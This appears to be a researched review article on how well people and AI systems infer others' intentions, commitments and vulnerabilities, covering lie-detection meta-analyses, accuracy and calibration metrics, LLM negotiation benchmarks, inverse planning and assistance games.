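# How well AI systems infer human intentions, commitments and vulnerabilities, and when this enables manipulation

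## What is being inferred and how accuracy is measured

AI systems can estimate what a person is trying to do, whether they will keep a promise or carry out a threat, and what would sway them, even when the person has stated none of this. The systems infer these things from cues, which are observable signs such as words, tone of voice or facial movements. The same estimate can help a person, as when an assistant works out what a badly worded request means, or it can be used for manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Measured accuracy depends a good deal on what the system is estimating and how researchers score it.

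Suppose a woman is selling a used car online and a software agent is bargaining for the buyer. After some haggling, she writes, "$9,000. This is my final offer." The agent has to judge what she wants, whether the offer is really final, and what pressure would change her mind.

### Four targets

The seller's intention is what she plans to do or is trying to bring about. Perhaps she intends to sell the car before she moves house and cares less about the price. Her later actions help test that guess, which looks right if she sells to a lower bidder who can collect the car tomorrow. Intentions differ from desires. Granhag (2010) notes in *On the Psycho-Legal Study of True and False Intentions* that an intention concerns a person's own action, that the person is usually set on carrying it out, and that they have often done some planning. The seller may wish for used-car prices to rise, but she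 can only intend something she would do herself, such as waiting to sell.

The words "final offer" are also a threat to stop negotiating if the buyer refuses. A commitment is a promise or threat about one's own future action. To find out whether the seller will keep this one, the buyer has to refuse and see whether she walks away or comes back an hour later at $8,600. If the agent pays the $9,000, nobody learns whether she would have kept it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the same difficulty in courts as the "selective label" problem, in which a judge who jails a defendant never sees whether that defendant would have reoffended.

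Resolve is how much a person will endure before giving way, so it is a quantity, whereas a threat is either kept or not. The seller might mean it when she walks away on Monday, and still write again on Saturday after five days without another buyer. What she endured before conceding shows the limit of her resolve. If she never concedes, an observer learns only that her limit was higher than what she endured.

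A vulnerability is a trait or circumstance that makes a person easier to influence against their own interest, such as a fear of conflict or rent due on Friday. No single move in a negotiation shows whether an AI agent has correctly guessed a person's vulnerability, so researchers have to compare the guess with something they measured separately, like a questionnaire score or a financial record. Even if the guess is correct, only an experiment can show whether exploiting the vulnerability would influence the person.

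Researchers can't see most of what a human seller is thinking, so *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human with a program. The program has a reservation value (the worst price it will accept), a degree of urgency, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The researchers know all three, and the language model negotiating with it has to infer them from prices and messages. They ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each and asked for the model's current beliefs as the talks went on. For every frontier model, the error in those beliefs stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, and stance was the hardest to infer. The model with the lowest belief error, Grok 4.20, did not get the best deals. It took 60% of the available surplus (the gap between the buyer's limit and the seller's), while Claude Opus 4.6 took 69%.

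In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a car sale with ten contract terms, and in some runs gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. The models, Qwen3-235B in the main runs, identified those priorities early and accurately in their written reasoning. Yet when only the seller had the list, the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off than with no list. So a high score for inference does not by itself show that a system can exploit what it has inferred, at least for these models in mid-2026.

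*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) combines the numbers in each proposal with what the negotiators say to estimate what they want. It assumes they speak sincerely and leaves deception and reservation values to later work. This is a reasonable way to study intention, but it would not help much in judging whether a seller's "final" offer is really final.

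### Past truth and future action

Most research on detecting deception concerns the past, such as where a suspect was on Monday or whether an insurance claim is genuine. Granhag observed in 2010 that research on lie detection and cues to deception, spanning more than thirty years and some 400 scientific reports, had dealt exclusively with accounts of past actions. *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* traces the later interest in lies about plans to the attacks of 11 September 2001, since catching such a lie offers a chance to prevent the crime.

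A lie about the past contradicts a fact that already exists, whereas a lie about what someone will do contradicts only their current state of mind. *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* defines a false intention as a future action that a person claims they will perform but does not intend to perform. This definition does not depend on whether the person later performs the action.

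Granhag distinguishes between judging whether a seller is sincere when she says she will walk away, what she really plans regardless of what she says, and whether she will in fact go. Whether she goes also depends on her memory, her circumstances and any second thoughts. Someone who announces X and later does Y may have been lying or may have changed their mind. An observer can't tell which from the outcome alone, so a broken promise is weak evidence of a lie.

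Granhag's solution is to assign participants their intentions, so that the researchers know whose stated intention is false. Half the participants plan a mock crime, such as leaving illegal material in a shopping mall, and prepare a cover story, while the other half plan an ordinary shopping trip. The researchers then stop everyone before they act and interview them. The experiment is less realistic because volunteers following an assigned plan have little to lose.

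Studies with real stakes usually score the outcome instead. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, used *Golden Balls*, a British television show from 2007 to 2009 in which two contestants talk for about twenty seconds and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize averaging over £13,000. A contestant who steals alone takes the whole prize, but if both steal, they get nothing. Contestants nearly always say they will split, but 46% steal. Although the title refers to deception, the researchers score the choice. Their algorithm also relies partly on the contestant's age and the size of the prize, neither of which is a sign of lying, so it can predict that someone will steal without detecting a lie. That may be enough for someone who only needs to know what the other person will do.

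Cues to lying may also be fainter when people talk about the future. Someone telling the truth about the past can draw on a memory that a liar lacks. People also seem to picture a plan in more detail when they intend to carry it out. But *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* points out that people imagine future events in less detail than past ones, so the difference between honest and dishonest speakers may be smaller. Accuracy in alibi studies is therefore a doubtful guide to how well anyone can judge a promise.

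### Hit rates, bias and base rates

Suppose ten sellers each write "this is my final offer". Five mean it and five are bluffing, and two judges read all ten messages.

| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere offers judged sincere | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Bluffs judged to be bluffs | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Correct verdicts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Offers judged sincere, rightly or wrongly | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

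Both judges in the table are 60% accurate, but they make different mistakes. A buyer who follows the trusting judge overpays three bluffers, and a buyer who follows the suspicious one drives away three honest sellers. Separate hit rates for truths and lies show this difference. The hit rate on truths is the share of true statements that a judge calls true (80% for the trusting judge and 40% for the suspicious one), and the hit rate on lies is the share of lies that a judge calls lies (40% and 80%). Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. Researchers measure it as the share of all statements judged true, which is 70% for the trusting judge and 30% for the suspicious one.

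In practice, people judging whether someone is lying also trade one kind of error for the other. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents and found that people without special training or aids were right about 54% of the time. In studies where people caught more lies, they tended to believe fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo attributed the differences between studies largely to how suspicious the judges were, and only slightly to their skill.

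The base rate is the share of lies, or of broken promises, among the cases a judge faces. Writing *b* for the base rate of lies:

accuracy = *b* × (hit rate on lies) + (1 − *b*) × (hit rate on truths)

If only one seller in ten is bluffing, the trusting judge's accuracy rises to 76% and the suspicious judge's falls to 44%, though neither has become better or worse at reading sellers. Levine, a communication researcher, concludes that accuracy at one base rate does not carry over to another. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, by Levine, Clare and colleagues, reports three experiments that found the straight-line relation between base rate and accuracy that the formula predicts. This matters for reading the older literature, because exactly half the messages were lies in 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analysed. Accuracy can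 also be compared with that of a constant guess. Viewers of *Golden Balls* predicted 53.5% of choices correctly, and always answering "split" would have done about as well.

Overall accuracy is nearly useless when the thing being detected is rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies, and assumes a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. At a sensitive setting, the test flags eight of the spies and 1,598 loyal employees. At a strict setting, it flags only 39 loyal employees but misses eight of the spies. The strict setting still classifies over 99.5% of the workforce correctly, though passing everyone without a test would be 99.9% accurate.

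### Ranking and calibration

The polygraph's two settings differ only in where the examiner sets the cut-off. Many predictors produce a score, and whoever uses it can flag more or fewer people by moving the cut-off. AUC (area under the curve) measures accuracy without depending on a cut-off. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For *Golden Balls*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy report an AUC of 0.71 for their algorithm and 0.53 for human viewers. Given one contestant who stole and one who split, the algorithm assigns the higher risk to the one who stole about seven times in ten. A systematic review cited in *Man and machine* found similar AUCs, from 0.64 to 0.73, for six tools that courts use before trial to predict reoffending or failure to appear.

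*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that AUC stays the same when only the proportion of positive and negative cases changes. This makes it fairer than raw accuracy for comparing studies with different base rates. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though patients at extreme risk would appear to be safe.

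Calibration is how well stated probabilities match what happens. If a well-calibrated predictor gives each of a hundred people a 10% risk of breaking a promise, about ten of them break it. In *Golden Balls*, when viewers' estimate of the chance of stealing rose by one percentage point, actual stealing rose by only 0.096 points. If a viewer rated one contestant at 80% and another at 30%, the real difference was roughly five points. For the algorithm, actual stealing rose by 0.964 points for each one-point increase in its estimate, close to the ideal of one. Few validation studies of court tools report calibration, according to *Man and machine*.

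The buyer's agent needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether to accept the seller's price. If the car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, accepting a price of $9,000 gains $1,000. Refusing gains $1,800 if the seller is bluffing and would come down to $8,200, and nothing if she is not. Refusing therefore gains more on average only when the chance of a bluff exceeds 1,000/1,800, or about 56%. Ranking sellers from most to least likely to bluff doesn't show which of them are above that threshold. The threshold also changes with the stakes, which is why Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUC value is high enough to label a model "useful".

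### How much the judge gets to see

An accuracy figure also applies only to the amount and kind of evidence used to measure it. The typical message in Bond and DePaulo's collection lasted 52 seconds, and in 94% of the groups the judges had no earlier chance to see how the speaker normally behaves. A *Golden Balls* clip gives about twenty seconds of face, voice and words. The car seller's message gives five words and a number. A year of chat history lacks cues such as a wavering voice, but it may contain earlier "final offers" and their outcomes, which supply a base rate for the person who made them, and it may mention the rent. Results from short clips therefore don't show how accurate a system would be with a chat history.

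People and algorithms in the same study may also work from different information. The *Golden Balls* viewers watched the whole conversation. The facial-analysis software could analyze, on average, only 56% of a contestant's video frames, but the algorithm was also given age, gender and the prize as numbers, and it had 302 earlier contestants to learn from. The algorithm did outperform the viewers, but partly because it had more examples to learn from. Even viewers who were told the right answer after each guess saw only twenty clips.

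More evidence about a counterpart's stance does not always help a model negotiate. Zhang and colleagues compared simulated counterparts whose wording reflected their true stance with others whose wording revealed little. All 13 models struck worse bargains when the wording reflected the counterpart's stance, although for four of them the difference was within the margin of error. The models conceded too much in response to friendly wording.

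## How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo found that people distinguish lies from truths with an average accuracy of 54%, only slightly better than guessing, and this figure is still the usual benchmark for human lie detection. Their analysis covered 206 documents dating from 1941 to 2005, in which 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 messages from 4,435 speakers. The judges correctly classified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

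In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages, one from each of 16 strangers. Half the messages were lies. Most judges were college students watching video with sound, and they had to decide on the spot. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the speaker, were trained as part of the experiment, or used aids such as polygraph records or a systematic coding of what the speaker said. About 12% of the groups of judges had a special incentive to judge correctly, while more than 40% of the groups of speakers had some incentive to be believed.

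Average accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across 292 groups of judges, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%, and the extreme scores came from studies with few judgments. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated the standard deviation between studies at about 4.5 percentage points. Selective publication doesn't seem to explain the average, because judges in the 73 unpublished documents were about as accurate as those in the published ones.

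Accuracy varied by only a few percentage points across conditions. Judges who saw silent video were right 50.5% of the time, against 53% for sound alone and 54% for video with sound. In experiments that compared formats directly, judges did better even with a written transcript than with silent video. Judges with some earlier exposure to the speaker were right 56% of the time, against 52% for those with none. Speakers with a reason to want to be believed looked less honest on video, whether or not they were lying. People talking to the speaker believed about 65% of what they heard, while onlookers believed about 56%. Controlled experiments, however, found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

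### Accuracy when lies are rare

In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine calls the higher accuracy on truths than on lies the "veracity effect" and attributes it to truth bias. Because of this effect, the 54% accuracy applies only when half the statements are lies. If one statement in ten is a lie, accuracy rises to 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%, or about 60%, but most of the judge's accusations are wrong. Out of 1,000 statements, 100 are lies, and the judge catches 47 of them. The other 900 are true, and the judge wrongly calls 351 of them lies. Only 47 of the 398 accusations, or about 12%, are right.

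| Share of statements that are lies | Correct verdicts | Accusations that are right | Correct verdicts if the judge believes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 1% | 61% | 1% | 99% |

A judge's verdict adds very little information beyond the base rate. A judge with these hit rates labels 47% of lies as lies, but also 39% of truths, so an accusation multiplies the odds of a lie by only about 1.2 (47/39). If a car buyer knows that one "final offer" in ten is a bluff, a friend's opinion that this seller is bluffing should raise the buyer's estimate from 10% to about 12%.

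This calculation assumes that hit rates stay the same as lies become rarer, which Bond and DePaulo doubt. People have some idea of where lies are common and become more suspicious there. Liars also have some idea of where people are suspicious, and if they can choose, they should lie where their targets are most trusting.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of nearly every experiment using equal numbers of lies and truths. The reanalysis can change how we should interpret the 54% accuracy figure, but independently confirming it would require new judges and speakers.

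### Weak cues

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested two explanations for people's low accuracy at detecting lies. Judges may rely on the wrong cues, or lying may produce few cues worth relying on. Surveys seem to support the first explanation. In 51 of 58 countries, the most common belief about liars was about their gaze, but looking away is not a valid sign of lying.

But people may not know what influences them. Hartwig and Bond correlated speakers' behaviour with judges' verdicts and found that eye contact mattered little (−0.15). Judges were much more likely to think a speaker was lying if the speaker seemed incompetent (0.59) or the account seemed inconsistent or ambivalent (0.49). Across 57 cues, those that accompanied lying also tended to be those that judges treated as signs of it, though the cues were only weakly related to lying. Ignoring direction, the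 average correlation was 0.09 with actual lying and 0.25 with the judges' verdicts.

Hartwig and Bond then used a "lens model", a method that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed for studying judgments made from uncertain cues. Suppose researchers record many cues for each statement, such as pauses and the number of details. They fit one equation that uses the cues to predict who is lying, and another that uses the same cues to predict whom the judges will call a liar. The judges' accuracy, expressed as a correlation, is then the product of three other correlations:

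accuracy = (how well the cues predict lying) × (how well the cues predict the verdicts) × (how closely the two sets of predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The 0.93 means that judges weight the cues in nearly the right way. Even if they weighted them perfectly and consistently, making the last two numbers both 1, their accuracy would rise only to 0.36. For comparison, Hartwig and Bond cite a review of 249 studies of other kinds of human judgment, in which the available cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80.

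The 0.93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond could not calculate it from individual studies. They instead divided 0.21 by the product of the other two numbers, which assumes that the errors of the two equations are unrelated. If the errors are as closely related as they usually are in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even then, the weakness of the cues would still be the main limit on how well people detect lies. The cues may be even weaker than 0.36 suggests, since the simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* indicate that publication bias and small studies may have greatly inflated many of their published effects.

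If people detect lies poorly because the cues are poor, teaching them about cues should not help much. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, tested this with 246 people in a replication of a 2017 study. Participants said which of 17 verbal cues they thought liars used more or less often, then judged whether each of eight accounts of an unpleasant experience was true. Half the accounts were invented, and participants received them as video, audio or transcript. On average, participants' beliefs matched the research on only 5.5 of the 17 cues.

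Participants with more accurate beliefs about cues gave true accounts slightly higher credibility ratings (a correlation of 0.14), as in the original study, but their beliefs had no relationship with their ratings of invented accounts (0.01). When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", knowledge of cues had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy on either truths or lies. The format also made no significant difference. Bogaard and colleagues suggest that most of the valid verbal cues are signs of truthfulness, such as coherence, and that lies vary too much to have recognisable signs in common.

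Participants correctly judged 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, an average of 49%. This is below Bond and DePaulo's average, but the accounts came from only 14 speakers, and a few unusually convincing liars could lower the score by this much. Participants believed about six in ten accounts whether or not they were true, so the veracity effect in this study came entirely from truth bias.

### Truth-default theory

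In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine proposes that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that the possibility of a statement being false usually doesn't occur to them. Levine once saw this as lazy thinking but now regards it as adaptive. Most people are honest most of the time, so believing them is usually correct, and communication would hardly work otherwise, though an occasional liar succeeds. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine applies the theory to AI and automated fact-checking, beginning with students who used references that AI had made up.

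Lie-detection experiments ask participants to look for lies, which disrupts their default assumption that others are honest. Levine (2021) proposes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that without such prompting, people's accuracy at detecting lies in real time approaches zero. Bond and DePaulo make the milder claim that the truth bias in laboratory studies may understate how trusting people are in daily life. On this view, the 47% figure overstates the share of lies people notice outside the laboratory.

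Levine argues that judges in experiments consistently do slightly better than chance because a small proportion of people are transparent liars, who usually give themselves away, while everyone else lies well. A simple calculation shows that this could explain the results. If judges always caught the transparent liars and believed 61% of everyone else, honest or not, they would be right about 61% of truths. They would also catch 47% of lies if about 13% of liars were transparent.

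For the remaining speakers, Levine says, judges respond to demeanour, the overall impression that a person's behaviour creates. How honest someone seems has little to do with whether they are telling the truth, so judges believe confident liars and doubt honest people who are nervous. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, gives the example of an honest autistic person whose demeanour strikes others as deceptive.

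Hartwig and Bond agree with Levine that a stranger's behaviour in a short clip usually reveals little about whether the stranger is lying. But Hartwig and Bond think cues could become more useful if interviewers found ways to make liars and honest people behave more differently. Levine thinks interviewers should ignore cues and demeanour and consider what the person says in light of everything else they know.

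Levine also makes a statistical objection to the lens model, arguing that cues occur together and that treating them as independent can give spurious results. The objection seems stronger against Hartwig and Bond's comparisons of single cues than against the 0.36 figure, which comes from equations that combine several cues and can allow for their overlap.

Some of the dispute is about what counts as a cue. Hartwig and Bond include plausibility, which has a correlation of only −0.11 with lying in their list. Levine treats plausibility as a property of the content, and thinks how well someone can assess it depends on what they know about the situation. For example, a mechanic might be able to judge whether a stranger's story about a used car is plausible when a student would have little basis for doing so.

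### Experts, confidence and individual judges

Experts whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, made up 12% of the groups whose lie detection Bond and DePaulo analyzed, or 2,842 people. In 19 studies where experts and non-experts judged the same messages, the experts were no better. In comparisons across studies, experts were right 54.5% of the time and non-experts 53.3%, but the gap nearly disappeared after adjustment for differences between the studies. Experts were somewhat less inclined to believe people, which would make them more accurate where lies are common and less accurate elsewhere.

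Levine notes that people generally overestimate how well they detect lies, and the poorly calibrated estimates of the *Golden Balls* viewers also suggest this. So someone's certainty about whether a person is lying is not a good reason to trust their judgment.

People also differ very little in how well they detect lies. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2022), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, report that age, education, cognitive ability, experience and several personality traits are unrelated to accuracy. They also reanalysed an experiment in which 50 people each answered eight short questions, on subjects like their parents' jobs, and lied in about half their answers. Everyone judged everyone else, which produced 19,348 usable judgments. Average accuracy was 55%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between judges and 8 between speakers.

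Each of those judges made nearly 400 judgments, and luck alone would spread their scores by about 2.5 points, which leaves hardly any room for differences in skill. The speakers' scores were based on just as many judgments, so most of the variation between speakers was real. In earlier work that Levine, Daiku and Masip cite, the ratio was even higher, with the standard deviation for speakers about seven times that for judges. Whether a lie is caught therefore depends much more on the speaker than on the judge.

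This is also a reason to be sceptical of people who seem to have a gift for detecting lies. If a hundred people with a true accuracy of 54% each judge 16 clips, about seven will get at least 12 (75%) right by luck. We should believe that someone has unusual skill only if they score as well again with new speakers.

### Questions, evidence and context

Some studies report accuracy above 70% when judges could question the speaker, had evidence or knew the background. Bond and DePaulo had already noted scattered results around 70%, which came from tests with few messages or from a subset of the judges. They considered random variation the most likely explanation for those results.

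That is a good reply to the claim that some people can read faces, but a weaker one to the studies of evidence and context, because those judges had information that Bond and DePaulo's judges lacked. Bond and DePaulo themselves complain that researchers had removed most of what people use to catch lies. Judges in the experiments had no time to make inquiries and didn't know what the speaker stood to gain. Researchers also told speakers when to lie, including people who would rarely choose to, so a speaker's reputation for honesty didn't help judges.

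When researchers ask people how they discovered a lie, people rarely mention a facial expression or a nervous voice. Most discoveries come days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence, another person or a confession. Discovering a lie this way is a different task from judging whether someone in a clip is lying.

Return to the woman selling her car, and suppose she says that another buyer has offered her $9,200. A buyer who has only her face and voice to go on is in much the same position as the judges in a typical experiment. Several things could improve the buyer's chances:

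- Knowing the context, for instance that similar cars nearby have been selling for $8,000, makes it possible to judge whether the story is plausible.
- With evidence, such as an advertisement in which she lowered the price this morning, the buyer can compare her account with something she doesn't control. The buyer might also ask about the other offer before mentioning the advertisement, to see whether her answer fits it.
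- A good question produces an answer that someone can check. "Could you forward me the other offer?" is more useful than "Are you sure?"

Levine therefore advises interviewers to investigate before they interview, and to revise their view of a story's plausibility as they learn more. The editorial *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* reports that Markowitz and colleagues also think context matters at least as much as verbal cues, but for a different reason. They argue that goals, genre and the relationship between the speakers change how liars talk, so the cues depend on the context. The editorial also describes a survey in which people who had narrowly escaped a fraud credited their knowledge of fraud about half the time. These self-reports are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that people catch lies through what they know.

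Levine found that observers are more likely to believe an answer if they have seen someone question the speaker, but they are no more accurate at judging whether it is honest. He calls this the "probing effect" and distinguishes it from strategic questioning, which draws out information that helps tell liars from honest people.

Professional interviewers can evidently be good at getting confessions without being good at judging the people who don't confess. In *Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment*, 243 people played a trivia game with a partner who was working for the researchers and encouraged them to cheat. Professional interviewers then questioned them in person or by video. They got confessions in 58% of cases where the experimenter had approved the lying and 79% where the experimenter had not, but their overall accuracy ranged from only 45% to 67%.

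Interview studies are also noisy. According to Levine, Daiku and Masip, in about 40% of the human lie-detection studies in one 2017 meta-analysis, each judge interviewed one person and made one judgment. With 50 such judgments, a score of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 57% to 83%. The benefit of context and evidence also depends on what information researchers supply, since sufficiently revealing evidence would make almost anyone accurate. Context and evidence probably help a good deal, but no single percentage describes how accurate people are when they have them.

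### A baseline for machines

People's 54% accuracy is a fair baseline for a machine only if the machine judges the same kind of short clips of strangers, half of whom are lying. Many machine studies report AUC instead of accuracy. Bond and DePaulo's results correspond to an AUC of about 0.57, assuming that the apparent honesty of truths and of lies each follows a normal distribution. A machine that reaches 0.70 on such clips, with speakers it has never encountered, clearly does better than people.

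If the AI system also has a year of messages, bank records or the other buyer's emails, it should be compared with a person who has the same material and time to read it. A system that beats 54% by finding a contradiction between two emails may be very useful, but people catch lies that way too. Another possible comparison is with trained coders. Bogaard and colleagues note that people using tools to score a statement's verbal content systematically sometimes average around 70%. Bond and DePaulo excluded such aids from their review.

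Lie-detection software should sometimes be compared with people who aren't looking for lies. If Levine is right, someone reading their messages would almost never think to question one, so software that screens every message for fraud could catch many more lies than the recipient does. But if only one message in a hundred is a lie, most of the messages it flagged would be honest unless its false alarm rate were very low.

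## How machines infer goals from actions and conversation

The car seller may reveal her goal without stating it. If she answers a low offer within a minute and asks how soon the buyer can pick up the car, she probably cares more about a quick sale than about the last few hundred dollars. Some methods infer goals by calculating how a person with each possible goal would act. Language models often infer them from text alone, with no such calculation built in.

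### Inverse planning

A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning runs the other way, inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as a theory of how people understand each other, but a machine can follow the same steps:

1. List the goals the person might have and give each a starting probability.
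2. For each goal, work out how likely someone who had it would be to take each possible action.
3. Observe what the person does.
4. Use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the goals that made those actions likely.

Bayes' rule here is:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last job is to scale the results until they add up to 1.

Suppose the seller wants either a quick sale or the highest price, and the two are equally likely. She asks how soon the buyer can collect the car, which is three times as likely from someone who wants a quick sale as from someone who wants the highest price. The odds that she wants a quick sale go from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. Then she offers to deliver the car that evening. If this offer favors a quick sale by the same ratio, the odds become 9:1, a probability of 90%.

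The delivery offer should raise the probability by the full amount only if it is new evidence. If the seller sends every buyer a template containing both lines, the probability should stay at 75%. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If only one seller in ten wanted a quick sale, the same two steps would bring the probability to just 50%.

Baker and colleagues get the likelihoods from a planner, which computes what it costs to reach each goal from each position. They then assume that people usually, but not always, take the best action:

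P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The parameter β sets how reliably people do this. For example, a walker can turn left towards a café or right towards a station, and a wrong turn costs one unit of effort. With β at 1.1, people turn left 75% of the time if they are heading for the café and 25% of the time if they are heading for the station, which is the same three-to-one ratio as before. With β at 2, seeing a single left turn raises the probability that the walker is heading for the café from 50% to 88%. With β near zero, people turn almost at random, so an observer learns almost nothing about their destination.

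Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing 16 participants 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings followed the model closely, even when the evidence was a route the dot had not taken. For example, participants thought goal B less likely when the dot went around a wall instead of taking a short cut to B through a gap in it.

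The version of the model that best matched people's ratings in this experiment allowed the goal to change along the way. A woman who stops in the street and runs back may have changed her mind or finished an errand, or she may just be erratic. A model that assumes she has a single fixed goal can only explain her movement as erratic. The experiment is good evidence of how people guess others' goals, but it doesn't show how often such guesses are right about real people, since the researchers drew the paths themselves.

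People also make mistakes, like walking to a locked door before going back for the key. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) handles this by modelling people who replan as they go. The system inferred goals accurately even from failed attempts and backtracking, and did better than earlier Bayesian methods. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) extends inverse planning to situations described in words. It keeps the β parameter, which covers random mistakes but not systematic ones, such as always leaving things too late.

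Someone who knows how observers reason can also choose actions to create a particular impression. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) applies this idea to animated characters, and a person could do the same to hide an intention.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces the short list of goals with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting this function from observed, optimal behaviour. For the car seller, the function might represent how much an extra $100 is worth to her compared with another day's wait. A system could use this to predict her response to new offers.

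Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that assigns zero reward to everything fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a driver earns 10 points for reaching the station. If the driver also gained a point for every kilometre closer and lost one for every kilometre further away, every route from home to the station would collect the same total of extra points. The best route would stay the same, so an observer couldn't tell which reward the driver has. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a 2002 proof by Magnac and Thesmar that adjustments of this general kind are essentially the only ambiguity left, provided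 the observer already knows how actions change the world and how much the person discounts the future.

That proviso leaves out a lot, because people act on their beliefs about the world. Suppose the seller turns down $8,800. She may want more money, she may be willing to take $8,800 but wrongly believe that another buyer is on his way with $9,200, or she may have misread the offer as $8,000. The buyer's best response depends on which of these explains her refusal.

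An observer who can determine either what a person wants or what they believe has a better chance of inferring the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of professional tennis players. Researchers can reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game, so they can use the direction of the serves to estimate how likely the server thinks each direction is to succeed. Economists more often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities and then estimate what they want. With a stranger selling a car, an observer can't safely assume either what the seller wants or that the seller's beliefs are accurate.

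Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst way to achieve it. The car seller's actions alone don't rule out the second explanation, and we reject it because of what we already know about people.

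### Assistance games

A machine that is meant to help someone can ask them what they want if watching them leaves the goal uncertain. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistance game as one in which a robot must act for a person but is initially unsure what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented the idea in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The robot and the person receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is.

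In another example, the buyer's own software agent can accept a price of $9,000 now or keep bargaining. The agent estimates a 60% chance that the buyer needs a car by Friday and a 40% chance that the buyer wants the lowest price. Accepting is worth $500 to a buyer in a hurry and costs a patient buyer $500, while continuing to bargain is worth nothing in either case.

- Accepting at once is worth 0.6 × $500 − 0.4 × $500, or $100 on average.
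- Asking first is worth 0.6 × $500, less perhaps $10 for the buyer's time, or $290.
- Announcing the deal and letting the buyer veto it is worth $300 if a veto costs nothing.

The agent can also learn from the buyer's actions. If the buyer recently paid extra for fast delivery of something else, and people in a hurry are three times as likely to do that, the chance that the buyer is in a hurry rises to 82%. Accepting at once is then worth about $318, but asking is worth $399. Asking remains the better choice until the agent is 98% sure. The agent defers because the buyer has information that the agent lacks, so the benefit disappears if the buyer answers carelessly or doesn't know what they want.

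Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute because the machine has to plan over everything it might learn later. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games in which one move is enough. The person chooses the action that best reveals the goal from those that are equally good for the task, and the robot interprets the action assuming it was chosen that way. For example, someone building with blocks might start with the piece that fits only one of the possible designs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method on a simple block-building example.

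Earlier work mostly used about ten or fewer possible goals, in small grid worlds. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raises the number to about 10⁴⁰⁰, which is closer to the variety of things people ask for. Fickinger and colleagues point out that a different difficulty arises when a robot serves several people who want different things, since each may gain by misleading it about their preferences.

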